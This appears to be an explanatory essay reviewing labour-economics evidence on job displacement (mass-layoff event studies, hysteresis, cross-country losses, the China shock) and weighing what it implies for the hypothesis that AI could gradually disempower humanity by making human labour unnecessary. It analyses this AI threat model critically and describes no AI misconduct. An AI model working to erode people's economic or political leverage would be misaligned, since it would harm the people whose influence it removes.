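# How permanent economic displacement is, and what that implies for gradual human disempowerment

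## What does gradual disempowerment claim, and what counts as permanent?

Economic displacement is the loss of work because an employer, an industry or a technology changed, rather than because of anything the worker did or chose. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly through factory closures, import competition and new machinery, asking who finds other work, how soon and at what pay. Gradual disempowerment is a newer and much broader hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them, without any sudden takeover. The hypothesis is harder to defend if people who lose their economic role usually find another, and more plausible if they often don't. Even then, lasting job loss among some workers is far from humanity as a whole losing its influence.

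### The economic argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the hypothesis. It treats the economy, culture and the state together. Its economic argument is roughly as follows.

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. Wages turn that need into influence. They give people money to spend, so firms make what people want to buy, and workers whom a firm cannot easily replace can bargain, strike or leave.
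3. AI that does most work better or more cheaply than people removes the need for them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people others to move to; AI might take those as well.
4. Competition pushes the replacement along. A firm that keeps people in jobs AI could do loses ground to one that doesn't, whatever its managers would prefer.
5. As income from work shrinks, so do people's purchasing power and their bargaining power.
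6. The loss could become effectively irreversible, because economic power also shapes politics and culture, which people would otherwise use to win their position back.

People stand to lose economic leverage, which is the influence they have because firms and states need their work, spending, taxes or capital. They use some of it deliberately, as when they boycott a company or refuse to work in an industry they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the influence nobody intends. Someone in a rich city can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas each benefit from helping to supply it, and none of them has to care about her. She can pay for it mainly because she does something useful for somebody else. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces), so ordinary purchases like hers shape much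 of what the economy does. If her work loses its value, then by default she loses her income too, and businesses no longer have a reason to sell her coffee.

Step 3 breaks with history. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to know which sums to do and what the answers meant. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI could take over those tasks too. They add that firms and students who think a machine will soon do a job have less reason to pay for learning it, so the supply of skilled people may shrink before the machine is ready.

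All of this requires AI to keep advancing, though not in a sudden leap. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such accounts share, whether or not they state it. If AI stalled after learning to do half of all paid work, the other half would still need people, and step 3 would describe a painful shift between jobs instead of an exit from paid work. Kulveit and colleagues present the outcome as a risk, not a forecast, and think people can still intervene.

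### The labour share, and two degrees of loss

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. If an economy produces $100 of goods and services and pays $60 in wages and benefits, the labour share is 60%. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines, land, software and shares in companies.

Kulveit and colleagues put the US labour share at around 60% of GDP and call it remarkably stable for over a century. That claim now needs some qualification, because labour's share in the business sector has fallen. It held between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charted a peak of 66.2% at the end of 1960 and readings mostly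 between 54% and 57% since 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. These business-sector figures are not directly comparable with Kulveit and colleagues' 60%, which covers GDP.

So most of the decline came before today's AI systems existed, and Barr saw "relatively little displacement" from AI so far. A falling labour share doesn't by itself show that machines are making people unnecessary, because profits can grow as a share of output while firms need as many workers as ever. The fall also does little to weaken steps 1 and 2, which require firms to depend on people but don't require labour's share to stay at 60%. American businesses still spend more than half the value of their output on labour.

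Workers' pay can also rise while their share of income shrinks. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while its labour share drops from 60% to 12%. For every $100 it used to produce, it now produces $1,000, and workers' pay doubles from $60 to $120 even though their share is a fifth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off in absolute terms but lose their part in deciding what the economy is for. In their version, the labour share drifts towards zero and people live on investments, state transfers or a universal basic income. Strong growth may hide this shift, which is part of the problem.

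In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop supplying things that only people want. If the price of necessities tripled while pay doubled, workers could buy a third less of them. Other goods might be nearly free at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues imagine abundant entertainment alongside unaffordable essentials.

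Evidence on incomes is mostly relevant to absolute disempowerment. A worker whose pay has recovered can still have less leverage than before, and a household living comfortably on a state payment may have very little leverage.

### Who or what loses

"Displacement" can refer to a worker, a generation, a place or human labour as a whole, and these don't recover together.

Suppose a town has 10,000 people of working age, 7,000 of whom have jobs. The paper mill closes and lays off 1,000 workers. Ten years later, a hospital and a parcel depot have opened and created 1,000 jobs. The town still has 10,000 people of working age and 7,000 are employed again, so its employment-to-population ratio, the share of working-age people who have a job, is back to 70%. But 600 of the new jobs went to people who moved in for the work or were still at school when the mill closed. Only 400 of the mill workers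 got one of the new jobs, most of them for less than the mill had paid. The other 600 mill workers retired early, left town or stopped looking for work.

So the town recovered, but most of the people who lost their jobs did not. The next generation did well enough because it never learned papermaking. The reverse is also possible. If all 1,000 workers had moved to a booming city and prospered there, they would have recovered, but the town would have lost a tenth of its working-age people and their spending in its shops.

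Human labour as a whole loses nothing in either version, because the hospital needed nurses and the city had work the newcomers could do. The gradual disempowerment argument concerns a case in which nobody in any town hires people at a living wage, because machines do the work for less. Averages make it easy to confuse one level with another. National employment can hold steady while a region is ruined, and a region's figures can improve because its unemployed residents moved out.

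### Three meanings of permanent

People call a loss permanent when it is long-lasting, lifelong, or irreversible. A long-lasting loss eventually fades, though it may take decades. People who suffer a lifelong loss never get back what they had, though those who come after them may be fine. A loss is irreversible when those affected no longer have any way to undo it.

A mill worker who is laid off at 55 and never earns her old wage again has a lifelong loss. It isn't irreversible in this sense, because an employer could hire her at the old rate or voters could elect a government that made up the difference, though perhaps neither will ever happen. In the town's earnings figures, the loss lasts only ten or fifteen years, until she and her colleagues reach retirement age and are no longer counted.

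Economists call some of the cases in between hysteresis, meaning that the effect of a shock persists after the shock itself is gone. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, used the idea to explain why unemployment in Western Europe had risen since the early 1970s and stayed high. British unemployment never exceeded 3.3% between 1945 and 1970, but it was about 12% by the mid-1980s.

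The mechanism they favoured works through wage bargaining. Suppose a recession cuts a firm's workforce from 100 to 80. The remaining 80 negotiate the highest wage that keeps all of them employed. The other 20 have no part in the negotiation. When demand recovers, the firm raises wages instead of rehiring them, so employment stays at 80 after the recession ends.

To see how persistent unemployment was, Blanchard and Summers fitted a simple equation to about a century of annual data:

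u(t) = a × u(t−1) + e(t)

Here u(t) is this year's unemployment rate, u(t−1) is last year's, e(t) is any new shock, and a is the fraction of a past rise that carries over into the next year. Blanchard and Summers estimated a at 0.93 for the United Kingdom and 0.90 for the United States. Taken literally, these estimates imply that about 48% of a rise in British unemployment would remain after ten years (0.93 to the power of 10) and about 35% of an American one. Hysteresis in the strict sense requires a to equal exactly 1, so that no part of the rise fades by itself. Blanchard and Summers also used the word more loosely for values close to 1, which make the effect long-lasting but not permanent.

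Even in the strict sense, "permanent" does not mean irreversible. Blanchard and Summers doubted that such a simple equation captured the record, because most of the persistence came from a few large jumps in the level around which unemployment fluctuated. One of those jumps was downward. American unemployment rose from 1929, stayed high through the 1930s, and then fell drastically in 1939 and 1940, mostly because of aggregate demand (total spending in the economy), in their view. On that account, a large enough rise in spending reversed a loss that had shown little sign of recovery for a decade.

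The disempowerment argument depends on the stronger claim that no such push would be available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have also lost, for good, every realistic means of restoring it. Machines replacing people in a job would not meet that standard, nor would a society's heavy dependence on machines. How long a loss has lasted is also a poor guide to whether it is permanent, because an election might end a fifty-year slump, while a loss could be irreversible from its first day if it removed the means of reversing it.

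### Recovered, compared with what?

A worker who again earns what she did before losing her job may still not have fully recovered, because her pay would probably have risen if she had kept the job. Suppose she made $50,000 a year at a mill, fell to $40,000 after it closed, and is back at $50,000 ten years later, all adjusted for inflation. If similar workers at mills that stayed open now earn $60,000, she earns $10,000 a year less than she would have without the closure, and that gap may last until she retires.

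The counterfactual is what would have happened without the shock. Researchers can't observe it, so they estimate it from comparable workers or places that the shock missed or hit less hard. If employment in similar towns rose from 70% to 75% over the decade, the mill town's return to 70% leaves it five points behind. If a national slump lowered employment in those towns to 65%, the mill town is five points ahead, and it would be a mistake to blame the closure for its remaining troubles.

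Comparing places that were hit hard with places that were hit lightly measures only the difference between them and misses any effect they share. If a technology lowered wages by 10% everywhere and by a further 5% in some towns, the comparison would find only the 5%. This limitation matters a good deal for AI because, if human labour as a whole lost value, there would be no unaffected economy to compare with.

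### What evidence on displacement can test

Research on layoffs, closures and new machinery can test how well people and places adjust when they lose the work they depended on. It can show how much pay workers lose and for how long, whether younger people avoid losses their parents could not, and whether people who move do better than those who stay. With enough cases, it can also show what recoveries depended on, such as employers in other industries who were hiring, skills that carried over, or a government with enough revenue to support people in the meantime.

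Studies of displaced workers cannot directly test what would happen if no other work needed people, because nobody has lived in such a world. The workers in these studies lost their jobs in economies that still ran largely on human labour, even where the next job was far away or badly paid. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about institutions. Even the most abhorrent regimes of the past relied on people to run them and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs, so we can only infer how institutions would behave without that reliance.

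Even a long record of recoveries or ruined towns could therefore neither refute nor confirm the hypothesis. Past recoveries happened under the conditions that AI is supposed to end, and a town can fail to adjust because its residents can't sell their houses or because their skills fitted only one plant, while human labour keeps its value everywhere else. Evidence about why displaced workers recovered is more useful. If they recovered mainly because other employers needed them, that gives little reason to expect a similar recovery when machines could do those other jobs too. If they recovered through savings, public money or political pressure, it matters whether people could still rely on those once their wages had gone.

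## Do workers recover after a mass layoff?

On average, workers who lose a long-held job in a mass layoff don't fully recover. Their earnings partly rebound, but after about twenty years, the longest researchers have followed them, they still earn less than similar workers who kept their jobs. Some people earn more within a year and others barely work again, and economists disagree about how common each outcome is.

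Researchers usually define a mass layoff as a cut of 30% or more in a firm's workforce within a short time. They study mass layoffs because workers who leave during one probably didn't leave over their own performance. Most of the people they follow had worked for the same employer for at least three years, and often for six or more.

The figures below are about established workers who lost good jobs, so they would exaggerate the cost of an ordinary layoff. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) estimate that American employers were making about 9 million layoffs a quarter in 2011, and they think that many and perhaps most job losses involve little hardship.

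### How economists measure the loss

The standard method is the event study. Researchers take tax or social security records, find workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, and compare them with workers of similar age, pay and length of service who didn't. They follow both groups for several years before and after. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, use a version that fits on one line:

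y(i,t) = a(i) + λ(t) + γ(k) + θ(k) × D(i) + b × X(i,t) + r(i,t)

- y(i,t) is what worker i earned in year t.
- a(i) is a constant for each worker, which absorbs lasting differences such as schooling or ability.
- λ(t) is a constant for each calendar year, which absorbs booms and recessions that affect everyone.
- k is the number of years since the layoff, and is negative before it. Each comparison worker takes the layoff date of the displaced worker she resembles.
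- γ(k) is the path that both groups' earnings follow around that date.
- D(i) is 1 for displaced workers and 0 for the comparison group.
- θ(k) is the extra change in displaced workers' earnings k years after the layoff, and this is the estimated loss.
- X(i,t) is anything else that changes over time (here, age squared), and b is its effect.
- r(i,t) is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

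Bertheau and colleagues measure each θ(k) from a starting point three years before the layoff. Suppose both groups averaged $50,000 at that point, and five years after the layoff the comparison group earns $54,000 and the displaced workers earn $43,000. Then θ(5) is −$11,000, or 22% of the displaced workers' earlier pay, even though their pay has fallen by only $7,000.

The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the layoff. Researchers can check that the paths ran parallel beforehand, but they have to assume this would have continued.

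Yearly losses add up over a career. Suppose a worker would have kept earning $50,000 a year after inflation, and her loss shrinks evenly from 30% in the first year to 20% in the twentieth. She loses $15,000 in the first year, $10,000 in the last, and $250,000 in total, or five years' pay. Economists usually discount later losses because money is worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the $10,000 lost in the twentieth year counts as about $4,000, and the total comes to roughly $169,000, or 3.4 years' pay.

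### What happened to American workers

Much of this research follows the design of *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). The study used quarterly earnings records for 5% of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986, a period that included a severe recession and double-digit unemployment in the western half of the state. Everyone in the sample had been with the same firm since at least 1974. About 9,600 of these workers left their firms between 1980 and 1986, and about 14,000 stayed. A departure counted as part of a mass layoff if the firm's employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak.

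Six years after leaving, workers from the mass layoffs earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, in 1987 dollars, a loss equal to 25% of their old pay. There was little sign of further recovery after the third year. Their earnings had slipped below the expected path about three years before they left, and were already about $1,000 a quarter short in their last quarter before leaving, when temporary layoffs had become more common. If Jacobson and colleagues had compared pay only with the year before the layoff, they would have missed nearly half of the loss.

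Their 25% estimate covers only people who had some earnings in Pennsylvania in every calendar year. About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never had earnings in the state again. Some of them retired, moved away or started businesses, and others presumably never found work. So the sample leaves out many of the worst cases, along with some people who did well elsewhere.

Von Wachter, Song and Manchester later used national Social Security records to follow workers for much longer. As Davis and von Wachter report, people displaced in the early 1980s at first lost more than 30% of their earlier earnings relative to the comparison group. Twenty years later, their earnings were still 15% to 20% below the comparison group's, so for someone who lost a job at 40, the loss would last until close to retirement.

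Davis and von Wachter used the same records to compare job losses in recessions with those in expansions. They studied men aged 50 or under who lost their jobs between 1980 and 2005 after at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. In the first year, men displaced during recessions lost 39% of their earlier earnings, and men displaced during expansions lost 25%. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were 15% to 20% for the recession group and about 10% for the expansion group.

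Workers laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years of their earlier pay over twenty years, discounted at 5%. Those laid off when unemployment was above 8% lost an average of 2.8 years of pay. On a salary of $50,000, those losses are $70,000 and $140,000.

The size of the initial drop seems to depend on the state of the labour market. Recovery is then about equally slow whether the labour market was strong or weak, so a larger initial drop still shows decades later. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a loss about 2.2 points larger in the third year, although unemployment accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between years. This relationship can't safely be extended to an economy in which most employers had stopped hiring people, because unemployment in these data never reached 10%.

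The strength of the local job market mattered in Pennsylvania too. In the long run, workers displaced around Pittsburgh lost $700 more per quarter than those around Philadelphia, where unemployment was much lower. But Jacobson and colleagues estimated that if the whole state's labour market had been as strong as Philadelphia's, the average long-term loss would have been only about 30% smaller.

### Did firms just let their weaker workers go?

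Firms choose whom to dismiss. If they keep their best workers, the ones they lay off might have fallen behind anyway, and an event study would overstate the layoff's effect. The constant for each worker controls for lasting differences in ability, but not for pay that was already about to fall.

Jacobson and colleagues tried to deal with this by letting each worker's earnings grow at their own rate, and the estimated loss became slightly larger. They also found that the earnings of people who had left firms without mass layoffs recovered within three to five years. The contrast is suggestive, though this group probably includes more people who quit for something better.

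*The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement* (Birinci, Park and See, 2023, revised 2025) has much more detailed data on mass layoffs, because Canadian law requires employers to file a form with the date and reason whenever a worker's earnings stop. Most other researchers have to infer departures from a change in the employer's identification number, which is unreliable. When Birinci and colleagues applied this method to 2008–2010, about 44% of the apparent departures had no form. Most of these were probably mergers and reorganisations that gave the employer a new number while people kept working. Of the departures with a form, 46% were layoffs and 21% were quits.

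In the Canadian data, the usual method, which counts workers who quit along with those who were laid off, gives an average short-term earnings loss of 28%. The loss was 54% for workers who were laid off and 22% for those who quit. Earlier studies may therefore have understated the initial losses of laid-off workers.

But Birinci and colleagues also found some support for the objection. Firms laid off less productive workers first, judged by their earlier pay and position in the firm's pay scale, and these workers did worst afterwards. People laid off nine months before the main month of the cuts lost about 60% of their earnings. The study found no sign that the most productive workers quit early, and those who did quit early also tended to have lower pay.

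Selection in whom firms lay off inflates the estimated losses, though counting some quits and mergers as layoffs has the opposite effect. Near-total shutdowns are a better test of how much selection matters, because a firm that dismisses almost everyone has little room to choose. Davis and von Wachter found similar losses when they counted only firms that had shrunk by at least 80%. Selection probably explains some of the average loss, but it is hard to see how it could explain most of it.

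The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem for the exact numbers. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at the same firm through 1986. That group is unusually secure, because many workers who escape one layoff later quit or lose their jobs. Bertheau and colleagues allowed their comparison workers to leave in ordinary ways, and found that restricting the group to stayers can double the estimated loss. An estimate based on stayers measures how much worse off a displaced worker is than if she had kept her job indefinitely. That is worth knowing, but it is larger than the loss from being at a firm that had a mass layoff in a particular year.

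The comparison can also understate the loss. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with former coworkers who had kept their jobs, the loss after five years was $1,200 a quarter instead of $1,500. Those coworkers' earnings had suffered too, so using them as the benchmark hides part of the loss.

### Why job loss costs more in Spain than in Denmark

Comparing a Danish study with an Italian one can be misleading because research designs differ so much. Bertheau and colleagues applied one design to seven European countries, studying workers aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at an establishment of 50 or more people. The table gives their estimates relative to the comparison group. Its last column shows how much of the fall in daily wages came from moving to an employer that pays everyone less.

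| Country | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after five years | Fall in employment after five years (percentage points) | Share of wage loss due to lower-paying employers after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 | 51% |
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 | 44% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 | 68% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 | 57% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 | about 100% |
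| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 | 49% |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 | 35% |

Spanish workers lost nearly three times as much as Danish ones after five years. Much of the gap between north and south comes from people who never worked again. Among workers displaced in 2010 in Spain, Italy and Portugal, 15% to 25% still hadn't found a job five years later. Permanent withdrawal from work accounts for roughly three quarters or more of the total fall in employment in those countries, and it was more common among women than men. Among those who found new jobs, wage losses followed the north-south divide less clearly. Portuguese workers had almost the same small loss as Danish ones.

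Differences in the workers, such as age or industry, explain little of this gap. In an earlier version of the research, *The Unequal Cost of Job Loss across Countries* (2022), Bertheau and colleagues found that countries' use of active labour market policies, such as help with job search and training, predicts a significant part of it. But with so few countries, many other national differences might predict it just as well. The Spanish figures begin in 2007, so they mostly cover the financial crisis and its aftermath and may make Spain look worse than it would in a normal decade.

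Still, similar layoffs did far more lasting harm in some countries than in others, so it is hard to treat the harm as a fixed consequence of having the wrong skills or the wrong employer.

### Why pay stays low

Economists call an earnings loss scarring if it remains years after the worker has found another job. Ordinary theories of job search have trouble explaining such losses. In the simplest versions, a worker looks for a while, finds a job much like the old one, and loses little more than the pay she missed while searching. Davis and von Wachter found that actual losses were about ten times as large as these versions predict. A richer version, in which people restart in worse jobs and work their way up, still produced less than a quarter of the actual loss.

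One explanation is the employer premium, the extra pay a worker gets at a high-paying firm compared with what she would earn at an average one. Economists estimate it from people who change employers. If workers' pay tends to rise by 10% when they join a firm from an average one, and to fall by 10% when they move back, the firm pays a premium of about 10%. A worker who loses her job there and finds one at an average firm loses the premium, even if she is as good at her work as before.

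Estimates of how much this matters vary widely. In Europe it explains between 35% and 100% of the lost wages, as the table shows. In Washington State, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) attribute 17% of lost earnings to it in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*. In Ohio it explains about a quarter of the loss, and about half for people laid off by manufacturing firms. For laid-off Canadians, Birinci and colleagues estimate that it explains 26% of the loss in the short term and 59% in the long term.

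Studies disagree partly because some measure premiums as a share of lost earnings and others as a share of lost wages. Earnings fall both because people work fewer hours and because each hour pays less, so a given premium makes up a smaller share of lost earnings than of lost wages. In a 2018 draft, Lachowska and colleagues found that premiums explained 11% of lost earnings but 25% of lost hourly pay. Accounting for this difference narrows the gap between the results for Washington and most of Europe but doesn't close it.

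Washington State's employers report hours as well as pay, so researchers can tell how much of a worker's lost earnings comes from each. Lachowska and colleagues followed about 3,000 people there who had been with one employer for at least six years before losing their jobs around the Great Recession. Five years later, they earned 16% less than workers who had stayed with their employers. In the first year, nearly all of the loss came from working fewer hours. By the fifth year, more than half came from lower hourly pay, which had dropped at the time of the layoff and barely recovered. Yet 70% of the displaced workers had moved to employers that paid similar workers at least as much as their old employers did.

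Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than half of the lost wages to lost matches. A match is the value that comes from a particular worker working for a particular employer. For example, a machinist may know the quirks of a plant's old equipment, and her manager may have learned which jobs to give her. Another employer might pay just as well on average but have no reason to pay for what she and her old manager had learned.

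Losing the use of industry-specific skills also explains part of the drop in earnings, but the Pennsylvania results limit how much. Displaced manufacturing workers who found jobs in the same narrow industry earned 20% less than expected about six years later. Those who moved to a different manufacturing industry lost 18%, so staying in the same industry gave workers no advantage. Those who left manufacturing lost 38%. Some of that extra loss may come from having skills that other sectors didn't need, but it may also reflect manufacturing's higher pay or a tendency for workers with the fewest options to leave.

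Time without work may matter more than any of this. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) found no average earnings loss among displaced workers who spent little or no time out of work, but large and lasting losses among those with long jobless spells. Workers with long spells also tended to end up at lower-paying firms, so some of the apparent loss of an employer's pay premium could result from a long search.

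Long joblessness can itself lower later earnings, as skills fade, employers grow wary and savings run out until workers accept any offer. But people with poor prospects also take longer to find work, and they would have earned less even if someone had hired them on the first day. Comparing short spells with long ones therefore can't by itself show whether finding work sooner would have prevented the losses. The finding does count against the idea that a layoff does lasting harm to everyone who goes through it, since workers who moved straight into another job showed no average loss.

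In each of these explanations, an employer still hires the worker, but for less than the previous one paid. The workers who did well were those whom another employer hired quickly, and in a gradual disempowerment scenario such employers become scarce.

### How much of the loss falls on a few people

An event study gives the average loss, and an average of 20% could mean that everyone lost a fifth of their pay or that one person in five lost all of it. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate each worker's loss separately, using data on 15,500 people who lost their jobs when West German firms closed between 2000 and 2005. Studying only closures limits the selection problem, because a firm that shuts down doesn't keep its best workers.

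They build a synthetic control for each displaced worker, a weighted average of several other workers whose earlier careers looked the same.

1. For each displaced worker, they find people at firms that didn't close with the same sex, education, occupation and broad industry.
2. From these they keep the 20 whose earnings over the previous five years were closest to hers.
3. They give each of the 20 a weight, so that the weighted average matches her earlier earnings, her age and the size of her firm as closely as possible. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and many are zero.
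4. After the closure, they subtract the weighted average of those people's earnings from her own.

In symbols, with Y for earnings and w(i,j) for the weight of comparison worker j:

effect(i,t) = Y(i,t) − Σ w(i,j) × Y(j,t)

Suppose three people have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and earn €50,000, €40,000 and €60,000 in the year after the closure. Their weighted average earnings are €49,000. If the displaced worker earns €41,000, her estimated loss that year is €8,000.

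Over five years, the average worker lost the equivalent of 1.26 years of pre-layoff pay. The most common loss was 0.28 years, or about three months' pay, but a minority with catastrophic losses, many of whom had years with no earnings, pulled the average up. Twenty-three percent of workers (3,631 people) earned more than their synthetic controls.

Outcomes varied widely even among similar workers at one heating and ventilation firm that closed in 2000. Of the 30 workers who met the study's conditions, nearly all had completed an apprenticeship, and 20 did the same kind of technical work. By the third year, they were earning on average about €18,000 a year less than their synthetic controls, a gap equal to 38% of their old pay. But only about a third had taken an immediate, sharp loss. Many recovered quickly, and some ended up earning as much as their controls or more.

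Hanushek and colleagues conclude that most displaced workers recover quickly, but their figures support a weaker claim. When they sort workers into ten equal groups by the size of the loss, the six groups with the largest losses don't, on average, return to their earlier path within five years. The most common loss can be small even when more than half of workers have a lasting one. The 23% who came out ahead didn't necessarily benefit from the closure, because even without one, roughly half of workers would earn more than their synthetic controls by chance.

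In American Social Security data, however, Davis and von Wachter report that the median worker's loss was about as large as the average loss and lasted longer, a pattern that a few very large losses couldn't produce. Hanushek and colleagues used a different method in a different country, and nobody has yet shown whether the method or the country accounts for the disagreement. Random ups and downs in individual earnings would also stretch Hanushek and colleagues' distribution of losses at both ends. But the distribution kept its shape when they tested alternative samples, and their average losses matched those from a conventional event study.

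#### Who adjusts quickly

Over five years, women lost an average of 1.6 years of pay and men 1.1, while workers with little education lost 1.9 and graduates 0.8. But everything Hanushek and colleagues could observe beforehand, including the worker's occupation, town and firm, explained only 17% of the variation in losses. On the day the firm closed, it would have been very hard to tell which workers would most need help.

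Hanushek and colleagues compared the quarter of workers with the smallest losses ("adjusters") with the quarter with the largest ("casualties"). Right after the layoff, nearly all the adjusters joined a new firm and over 60% changed industry. Within a year, most earned a higher wage than their synthetic controls. They generally moved to firms that paid about as well as their old one and got better positions there.

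Only about 40% of the casualties had a new employer in the first year, but over five years they changed firms about as often as the adjusters did. They changed occupation more often, 1.35 times on average compared with 0.85. Their new firms paid premiums about 20% lower, but their own wages fell by around 60%, so they were also in worse jobs within those firms. By the fifth year, a quarter were still out of work, and only 7% had returned to a wage close to their old one.

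Adjusters moved and settled sooner than casualties even when both had lost their jobs at the same firm and had the same sex, age group and occupation. Hanushek and colleagues found this by comparing 855 such pairs. Few people in either group gained a higher qualification, so retraining doesn't explain the difference.

These findings don't show that moving quickly caused the recovery, because Hanushek and colleagues grouped people by outcome, and someone with a good offer will naturally move fast. Small differences in ability, family circumstances and luck could all have contributed. But the results fit those of Fallick and colleagues, who also found that lasting losses were associated with long periods out of work. Both sets of results are consistent with a labour market in which the first job after a layoff matters a great deal and some people happen to get a good one.

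### Deaths and children

The losses can extend beyond earnings. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) linked the earnings records of Pennsylvania men from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. It found higher death rates among men who had lost long-held jobs at shrinking firms.

A parent's job loss can also affect children. The Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* reports that children are more likely to repeat a grade at school in the years just after a breadwinner loses a job. It also describes a Canadian study in which children whose fathers lost a job when the children were between 11 and 14 earned 9% less than their peers as young adults. The effects of a layoff can therefore reach a new generation, even if it never worked in the industry that closed.

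## Did the regions hit by Chinese imports recover?

By one measure, the hardest-hit parts of the United States recovered. By 2019, they had more than replaced their lost factory jobs, relative to places that faced less Chinese competition. But the recovery took over a decade, the share of working-age people with a job probably stayed lower, and very few of the new jobs went to former factory workers.

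The China shock is the rapid growth of Chinese manufactured exports from the 1990s to about 2007, and its effects on competing producers elsewhere. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) reports that American imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007 (in 2007 dollars). American exports to China reached only $57 billion that year. By 2007, China supplied over 40% of America's imported luggage, toys and rubber footwear, and over 30% of its imported clothing and furniture.

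Many economists had expected the damage to be spread across the national workforce. They thought a furniture worker in North Carolina who lost her job would change industry or move away, and end up little worse off than someone in Houston with similar skills who had never made furniture. Research on mass layoffs already gave reasons to doubt this, but it mostly tracks individual workers. Economists could also use the China shock to study what happens to a local economy when many of its employers shrink at the same time.

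### How economists measure a region's exposure

Autor, Dorn and Hanson divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most residents both live and work. They then calculate how exposed each zone was by combining its mix of industries with the national growth of Chinese imports in those industries. In their later studies the formula is:

exposure(i) = Σ s(i,j) × g(j)

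Here s(i,j) is the share of zone i's workers who were in industry j at the start, and g(j) is the growth in US imports of industry j's products from China, as a percentage of the American market for those products. The sum runs over all industries.

Suppose 10% of a zone's workers make furniture and 5% make toys, and Chinese imports grow by 20% of the furniture market and 40% of the toy market. The zone's exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 40, or 4 percentage points. Another zone might also have 15% of its workers in manufacturing, but in cement and printing, where Chinese imports barely grow, so its exposure would be close to zero. Autor and his coauthors adjust for the size of the manufacturing sector in their main estimates, so they are in effect comparing zones like these two. A general decline of American manufacturing would hit both zones and couldn't by itself explain a gap between them.

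Another problem is that imports also grow when Americans buy more. If demand for electronics booms, imports rise, but American electronics plants may hire as well, which would hide some of the harm from Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues therefore use an instrument, a variable that moves with the cause they want to study but should have no other connection to local employment. Their instrument is the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland.

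They first predict each American zone's exposure from the eight countries' imports from China and the zone's industry mix ten years earlier. Then they estimate how employment changed with predicted rather than actual exposure. If sales of Chinese furniture surged in Spain and Japan as well as in the United States, the cause was probably something in China, such as market reforms or more productive factories, rather than American shopping habits.

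In a simple comparison, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade went with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing. Correcting the comparison with the instrument raises the estimated fall to 0.60 points.

The instrument could still fail. Demand for the same goods might have risen in all nine countries at once, in which case the estimates would again understate the harm. It would be a bigger problem if automation was weakening the same industries throughout the rich world and Chinese firms merely filled the gap. Autor and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by about 8% a year from 1998 to 2007, roughly twice the American rate. They also checked the decades before the shock. The zones that Chinese imports would later hit were better than others at keeping manufacturing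 jobs in the 1970s, and only very slightly worse in the 1980s. If these places had already been in a long decline, it should have been visible by then.

### Years of losses with little sign of recovery

In their 2013 study, which covered the years up to 2007, Autor and colleagues compared a zone at the 75th percentile of import exposure with one at the 25th. They estimated that between 2000 and 2007 the more exposed zone would lose an extra 4.5% of its manufacturing workers. Its employment-to-population ratio would fall by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and its average weekly earnings would fall by about 0.8% relative to the other zone's.

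People did not leave the exposed zones in significant numbers. More of them claimed federal disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. Spending per resident on this insurance rose more than thirty times as much as spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

These results left open whether the exposed zones just needed more time. *The China shock*, a 2016 review of the evidence by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, still found that wages and labour-force participation stayed low for at least a decade. Nationally, they wrote, offsetting job gains in other industries had "yet to materialize".

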